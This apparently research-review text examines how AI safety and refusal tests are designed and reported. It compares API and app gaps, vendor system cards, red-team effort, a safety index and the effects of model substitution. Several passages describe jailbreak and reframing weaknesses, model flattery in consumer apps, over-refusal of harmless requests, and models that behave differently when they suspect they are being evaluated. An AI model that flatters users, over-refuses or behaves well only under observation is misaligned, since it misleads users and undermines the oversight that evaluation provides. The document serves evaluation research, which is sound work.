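| Judge | Gemini, API stricter | Gemini, app stricter | ChatGPT, API stricter | ChatGPT, app stricter |
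|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

Lipphardt and colleagues concluded that the apps were consistently more restrictive than the API. All three judges' scores showed a gap in that direction for both products, but its size ranged from 2 to 73 points depending on which judge scored the same answers.

The two human judges found so few differences that chance could explain their results. Even GPT-4o's 18-to-9 split on Gemini would occur by chance about one time in eight if neither route were stricter. Only Claude Haiku's verdicts are clear on their own, and they often conflicted with the human judges' verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 for judgements of which answer was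 more moderated.

The fourth judge was a small classifier trained to label single answers as moderated or not, and its results differed from the others' on which version was stricter. For ChatGPT, it labelled 86% of the app's answers as moderated and 26% of the API's. For Gemini, it labelled 78% of the app's and 89% of the API's, so the API looked stricter. Averaging the two products gives 82% for the app and 58% for the API, which hides the reversal for Gemini.

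Much of the disagreement probably comes from the word "moderated". In 54% of the cases where judges disagreed most, an answer contained both real information and warnings, and the judges differed on whether the warnings counted as moderation. ChatGPT's app answers were also about twice as long as its API answers, which left more room for warnings. That may be why Claude Haiku rated the app stricter so often. The gap might have been much smaller if the judges had rated only whether each answer gave usable harmful help.

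The study has no harmless control messages, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether the apps were better at spotting dangerous requests or more cautious about everything. The researchers consider stricter apps unfair because people who can program and pay for the API get fuller answers than the general public. Steel and colleagues treat stricter apps as protection. Deciding between these views requires knowing which answers the apps withheld and from whom, since a refusal may deprive a user of a history lesson or protect other people from an attack.

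### Copying the app's settings

If the gap came mainly from the app's system prompt, researchers could add that prompt to their API requests and get the same results as an app test for the cost of an API test. Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tried this in a study published in September 2026.

The researchers sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the consumer app. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery. None of these is a refusal test, but the controls were stricter than in the other studies. The researchers turned off memory, switched off tools where they could and repeated each question five times. They also sent each question by both routes within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to fall between the two. They still could not confirm that both routes used exactly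 the same model.

Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest differences came from a test of flattery, which presents a personal dispute to the model twice, with the roles reversed the second time. A model that sides with the storyteller both times is probably flattering them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27.4% of the disputes through the API and 55.8% in the app. Six of the seven systems flattered more in the app. GPT-5.3 Instant flattered slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

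Haiku 4.5 is also the model that resisted nearly every attack through both the API and the consumer app in the McGill audit. Evidently, a model can show little difference in attack success between the two and still lose much of another kind of safe behaviour.

Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests. For the five systems with such copies, the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The 6.5 is larger than the 3.4 partly because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out in this average. Changing the settings that control randomness had no clear effect on accuracy either, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons.

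The experiment shows that outside researchers can't yet turn an API test into an app test by copying the system prompts they can see. It doesn't prove that system prompts are unimportant, because the copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Anthropic, which has its real app instructions, found that adding them made a large difference to harmful answers from Claude Fable 5.1.

### A dispute about election answers

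Companies sometimes respond to a bad result by saying that the testers reached the model through the wrong route. In October 2026, a consulting firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. About a third of Claude's answers and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated.

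McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic disputed the result. The company said part of the test used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web. If so, the use of the API doesn't explain Claude's errors, though a full comparison of the API and the web would be better evidence than either statement.

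The objection is reasonable in principle, because companies do add election safeguards to the app alone. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company added official information on registration, deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT that October. A test of the same model through the API could easily miss this information.

In a similar dispute in 2024, Meta and Google objected to a test because it had used APIs, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Reporters then put six questions to each of four apps. Meta AI and Gemini gave cautious stock answers that sent users elsewhere for information, which supported the companies' objection. ChatGPT and Claude gave some better answers than before but never pointed users to the voting websites that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to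 recommend. The reporters had shown the companies the questions in advance, and weeks had passed since the first test, so the switch from APIs to apps may not fully explain the improvement.

Claude's errors also show that refusing well doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Anthropic tests its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The test checks whether Claude declines the harmful requests and helps with the legitimate ones, so a model could get a perfect score and still give someone the wrong registration deadline.

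### Why no fixed correction works

Although the app is often stricter than the API, an API result is not a reliable worst case for the app, and no single ratio converts one to the other. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT's attack success rate in the app was 0.62 times its rate through the API. Applying that ratio to the API results for Gemini and Claude would give app rates of about 38% and 1%, but the actual rates were 67% and 7%.

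An average gap, even one taken over more systems, can't reliably correct the score of a single system. In the Stanford study, subtracting 3.4 points from every API score would give the right overall average for the apps. But the gaps for individual systems and benchmarks ranged from about 3 points in the app's favour to 28 in the API's, so any one corrected score could still be badly wrong. It is also uncertain which route will score higher, as GPT-5 and Gemini show, and a company can change either route without notice.

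An API result isn't a reliable worst case for products that other companies build on the same model either. Developers usually add instructions, tools or memory, and these can weaken refusals, as the DrugAgent harness did in the chemistry study. Steel and colleagues argue that the API result sets a minimum level of safety for these products, which is true when a developer passes requests through unchanged.

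Testers therefore need to test the app to make claims about what the public will get, and the API to make claims about what developers will get. Automated tests of apps are difficult mainly because providers block automated access and may forbid it in their terms of service. Money is a smaller obstacle. The whole McGill audit cost about $42 in API fees, plus the use of a university computer, and the app tests ran on free accounts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies offer an API that behaves as much like the app as possible. It would need to include the app's filters and its way of choosing between models, which outside testers can't copy.

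## How developers report safety tests, and what a fuller report would contain

To interpret a refusal rate, readers need to know how the testers worded the requests, which product they tested and how long they kept trying after a refusal. For a new model, the developer's system card is often the only place to find out. System cards have no common format, so each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

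Companies used to publish much less. When Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety in 2024, they checked 24 prominent models for published results on five safety tests. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, had none. Only three of the 24 had up-to-date results on HarmBench, the test that covered jailbreaks. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but testers of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

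### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers much more than direct requests. Its basic test uses single messages in seven languages, on 16 topics from the company's usage policy. But Anthropic pairs the harmful messages with harmless ones on the same topics and runs both sets twice, once through the API without a system prompt and once with the consumer app's instructions. The harmful-answer rates below are 100% minus Anthropic's harmless response rates.

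| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, app | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about one and a half times as often as Opus 5 through the API, but only a third as often with the app's instructions. If Anthropic had published results for only one of these settings, readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model gave fewer harmful answers in the other. The app's instructions also made all four models refuse harmless requests more often, by less than one percentage point.

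Anthropic also tests longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. For two topics, the card gives Fable 5.1's results on both kinds of test.

| Topic | One message, API | Several turns, API | One message, app | Several turns, app |
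|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% | 100% | 94% |

In single-message tests through the API, the model handled self-harm almost perfectly, but it fell short in 40% of longer conversations. Part of that difference comes from a stricter standard, since one poor answer can fail a whole conversation. Anthropic's reviewers also objected to replies that acknowledged self-harm can bring relief, even when those replies discouraged it and pointed the user to human help. The 40% therefore counts conversations with behaviour that Anthropic considers inappropriate, not necessarily dangerous instructions, and single messages rarely brought that behaviour out.

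The multi-turn rates have margins of error but no conversation counts. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals and the conversations are independent, 60% ± 14 points implies about 47 conversations and 84% ± 6 points about 140. The perfect score for child safety in the app has no margin of error. If it also came from about 140 conversations, a true failure rate of 2% would still be consistent with a perfect score.

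The card says much less about reframing. Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5. It gives no rate for either weakness, so readers can't tell whether they affect one conversation in fifty or one in three. The summary of the Opus 5 card, however, highlights the model's high rate of harmless answers to single-message requests.

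The cybersecurity chapter of the same Fable 5.1 card is far more informative about determined users. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they got one, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical parts. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

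Anthropic's automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model for each task. It detects when the safeguards block it and can go back and try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal, so an empty answer can't count as a success.

The cybersecurity results therefore include the effort spent, the safeguards in place and whether the output worked. Anthropic ran the tests in the two tables above without its additional production safeguards, and the results don't show how much effort a harmful answer took. A cyberattack is easier to check automatically than advice about drugs or harassment, which may explain some of the difference. But that doesn't explain why the card has no rate for role-play, since Anthropic already has judges that can score the answers.

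### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, also released in September 2026, on difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers. In some scenarios, no single request is openly harmful and the danger comes from the wider context, as with the school map that ChatGPT gave to CCDH's researchers. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Its safety overview presents these results as comparisons between the two models and refers readers to the full system card for details. A comparison shows the direction of change, but someone deciding whether to use Astra also needs to know how often it responds unsafely and how often it refuses harmless requests.

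OpenAI gives rates for cybersecurity jailbreaks and attributes Astra's higher refusal rate to new training of the model itself. This is useful to developers who use the API with different filters.

An older OpenAI test shows how a company can measure reframing with little extra work. For its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its ordinary refusal test and scored the answers with the graders it already used for plain requests. The share of answers that were not unsafe ranged from 98.7% to 99.6% across four topic groups. A developer could publish the score for each plain request next to the score for its modified version, which would give a controlled estimate of the gap between them.

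High scores on known jailbreaks are limited evidence of how a model will handle unknown ones, because a developer can train against any attack it has already seen. The test's name can also mislead readers, because OpenAI calls it StrongReject, after the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, but measures something different. OpenAI reports whether an answer broke policy, while the benchmark's formula rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

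### Bad results in reassuring summaries

Few people read a 200-page system card to the end, so it matters where a company puts an unfavourable result. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, criticises Anthropic for quietly reporting declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. One decline was in how the model handled self-harm risks. The reviewers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

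Anthropic did better on this point in the later Fable 5.1 card. In the opening summary, it calls the results mixed and acknowledges that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. But it mentions the model's weakness to academic and historical framings only in the detailed discussion, about 60 pages later.

### Connecting a test to the system people use

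A company can report a test honestly and still leave readers unsure whether the result applies to what they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models for others. The researchers looked for a "chain of custody" from the published test to the live system, which would need three things:

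- an identifiable version of the model that the developer tested
- a version name, visible through the API, for the model now answering
- a clear account of which changes lead the developer to repeat its tests or to narrow its earlier safety claims

None of the 13 providers' public documents met the whole standard. Some providers may keep such records privately, but those don't help outside testers or customers.

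The researchers also ran four small tests of live systems. They found that behaviour could vary with the company hosting DeepSeek V3, with the language of the request, and over 30 days. Models also sometimes steered a conversation somewhere safer without refusing. The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't show what caused each variation. They argue that outsiders couldn't identify the cause, because no public record connects the live system to a particular tested model. The readers who saw GPT-5's results change between August and October 2025 had the same problem, since the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" stayed the same.

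Sometimes the model that answers isn't the one named in the results. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which runs independent tests of AI models, counted the substitute's answers, so its published results combined the two models. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the response, so a tester who saved only the responses could have missed it.

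Those were tests of ability, but refusal tests have the same problem. If a safer or weaker model answers in place of the one named in the report, a harmless answer may be little evidence of how the named model behaves. Publishing both scores, as Vals AI does, is better than choosing one, because customers who want to know what the product does need a different figure from researchers who want to know what the model does.

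### An outside safety index

Outside testers can avoid some of these problems by giving every company's models the same tests. Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index combines four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer, and data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. The first version also leaves out requests to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

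Artificial Analysis gives each model both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The overall score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the API. The same separation would have made the Claude results in RefusalBench easier to interpret.

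A single score still hides a lot. Suppose the index were an ordinary average with two thirds of the weight on refusal. On RefusalBench's figures, Kimi K2.6 refused 100% of openly dangerous biology requests and complied with 8.5% of harmless ones, so it would score

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 8.5 \approx 69.5$$

A hypothetical model that refused only 60% of the dangerous requests and complied with 90% of the harmless ones would score 70. The first model is nearly useless to a biologist and this one is dangerous, yet their scores are almost the same. The two-thirds weight is only an illustration, but any average of the two rates can give very different models similar scores, so readers should look at the rates as well.

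Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The index is meant to simulate a motivated user, who can download an open-weight model and leave the filters out. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what such a user could get from each model, but it is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

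### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-documented test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In these evaluations, testers typically give a model a task and a chance to misbehave, then look at what it does.

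The 96% figure does not apply directly to refusal tests. In an alignment evaluation, the misbehaviour has to come from the model, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects an observer can defeat the purpose of the test. In a direct-request test, the request itself is harmful, and the model should refuse it whether or not the user is real. A model that suspects a test might also refuse more readily because it expects to be graded, or less readily because it treats the request as an exercise.

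The best available evidence comes from an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic weakened the internal patterns that accompany the model's awareness of being tested, then repeated its behavioural tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes the result that some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while most other results hardly changed. Cooperation with misuse is close to what a refusal test measures, so ordinary refusal rates may be slightly too favourable. But editing a model's internal patterns can change more than the intended one, as the role-play experiments showed, and the result covers only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

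Testers often measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested by counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test. That count may be too low for newer models. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the model as among the most capable it has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Testers could measure the effect more directly by pairing each standard request with one that has the same aim but reads like an ordinary user's message, with typing errors and irrelevant detail, and comparing the harmful completion rates. OpenAI's use of requests from real conversations goes some way towards this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in an update six days after publication, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution is about alignment tests, but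 it applies equally to a model that refuses every request in a standard set.

### A worked example

A fuller report would give separate results for each way of asking, route and level of effort. The table below does this for an invented model. Each cell shows the number of tries that produced usable harmful help, the rate and a 95% interval.

| How the tester asks | Effort | API, no system prompt | Consumer app, all safeguards on |
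|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | One message | 4 of 400: 1.0% (0.4–2.5%) | 1 of 60: 1.7% (0.3–8.9%) |
| Reframed | One message | 48 of 400: 12.0% (9.2–15.6%) | 6 of 60: 10.0% (4.7–20.1%) |
| Plainly | Up to 20 turns | 5 of 100: 5.0% (2.2–11.2%) | 2 of 60: 3.3% (0.9–11.4%) |
| Reframed | Up to 20 turns | 30 of 100: 30.0% (21.9–39.6%) | 12 of 60: 20.0% (11.8–31.8%) |

A developer who published only the first cell could truthfully say that the model withheld harmful help 99% of the time. Readers could not tell from that cell that the same model gives harmful help in 30% of reframed conversations through the API.

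The report would also need results on harmless requests. Suppose the model refused 4 of 400 such requests through the API and 6 of 60 in the app. The app would look somewhat safer in long conversations, but it would also refuse a tenth of harmless requests.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small counts. If *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* the number of independent tries, the limits are

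$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For one failure in 60 tries, *p̂* is 0.0167, and the formula becomes (0.0487 ± 0.0455) / 1.064. The limits are about 0.003 and 0.089, or 0.3% and 8.9%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give a lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate.

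An interval that wide allows for a model that fails once in 300 tries or once in 11. Ten failures in 600 tries would give the same 1.7% rate with an interval of 0.9% to 3.0%. Small samples also make comparisons less certain. In the app, harmful answers to single messages rose from 1 to 6 with reframing, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine if reframing had no effect. Through the API, the rise from 4 to 48 in 400 is too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

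The report should give the number of different requests as well as the number of tries, because repeats of the same request add little evidence.

A developer could publish these rates without knowing how often people ask in each way, because readers could weight the rates by their own estimates.

The table would have to come with some details, most importantly the exact model version, the test dates, the system prompt, and the memory and reasoning settings, since the earlier experiments showed that several of these can change a result. For each blocked request, the report should state whether the model or a classifier stopped it and whether a substitute model answered. It should also give the judge's error rates on a sample of human-labeled answers, separately for plain and reframed requests, because answers to reframed requests may be harder to judge.

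Developers could also state in advance what result would make them delay a release or add safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's tests of biological risk on this point. Scores rose, the company judged that they had not crossed its next threshold, and he asked how high a score would have to be to cross it. A refusal rate has the same weakness unless the developer has committed to a figure that would count as failure.

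### Cost, misuse and ageing tests

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing this much. The first is cost, because every extra way of asking multiplies the number of tests. But the invented report needed only 1,240 harmful tries and 460 harmless ones, and programs could run and score nearly all of them. A provider that blocks automated access to its app can exempt its own tests.

Checking whether the answers would work is the expensive part. GAO consulted specialists about the plans from four chatbots, and no company could do that for every answer. But in the invented report, specialists would only need to read the 108 answers that the judge marked as harmful, plus a sample of the others to estimate how many harmful answers the judge had missed. That would be a few days' work for a company that already pays outside testers for 74 hours of attacks.

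A detailed report could also help attackers by showing them where a model is weakest. This risk is serious when a developer has found a jailbreak but not yet fixed it, and it justifies delaying publication. It is a weaker reason to withhold a model's overall refusal rate on role-play prompts. Anthropic has already said publicly that fictional and academic framings can weaken its models' refusals. The percentage would add little for an attacker but would be very useful to a school choosing a chatbot. Developers can keep the prompts private and combine the most dangerous topics into one category so that the table doesn't single out a particular weapon.

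Secrecy also limits what readers can learn. GAO withheld which chatbot produced which result, so readers know that four leading products failed but not whether one was much harder to break than the others.

The hardest objection to answer is that tests go out of date. Once prompts are public, developers may train on them, which raises scores without making the model much safer. If the prompts stay private, outsiders can't check the results. Changing the test also breaks the comparison with earlier models. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) with 16 new scenarios and ten conversations for each. The new version also marks partial help as harmful, so even an unchanged model would get different results.

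When Anthropic updates its tests, it also runs them on older models and warns that the older models' new scores differ from those in earlier cards. A developer could go further by keeping a small fixed test set to track long-term trends, adding a new private set at each release, and letting an outside tester see both. A model that improved only on the fixed set would probably have learned that test.

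### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI require some reporting, but not at this level of detail. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That covers help with biological weapons but leaves out most of the fraud, harassment and self-harm requests in ordinary refusal tests.

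New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law specifies how a company must word its test requests, which product it must test or how long its testers must persist, so a developer could comply with both without publishing how often its model refuses harmful requests framed as role-play.
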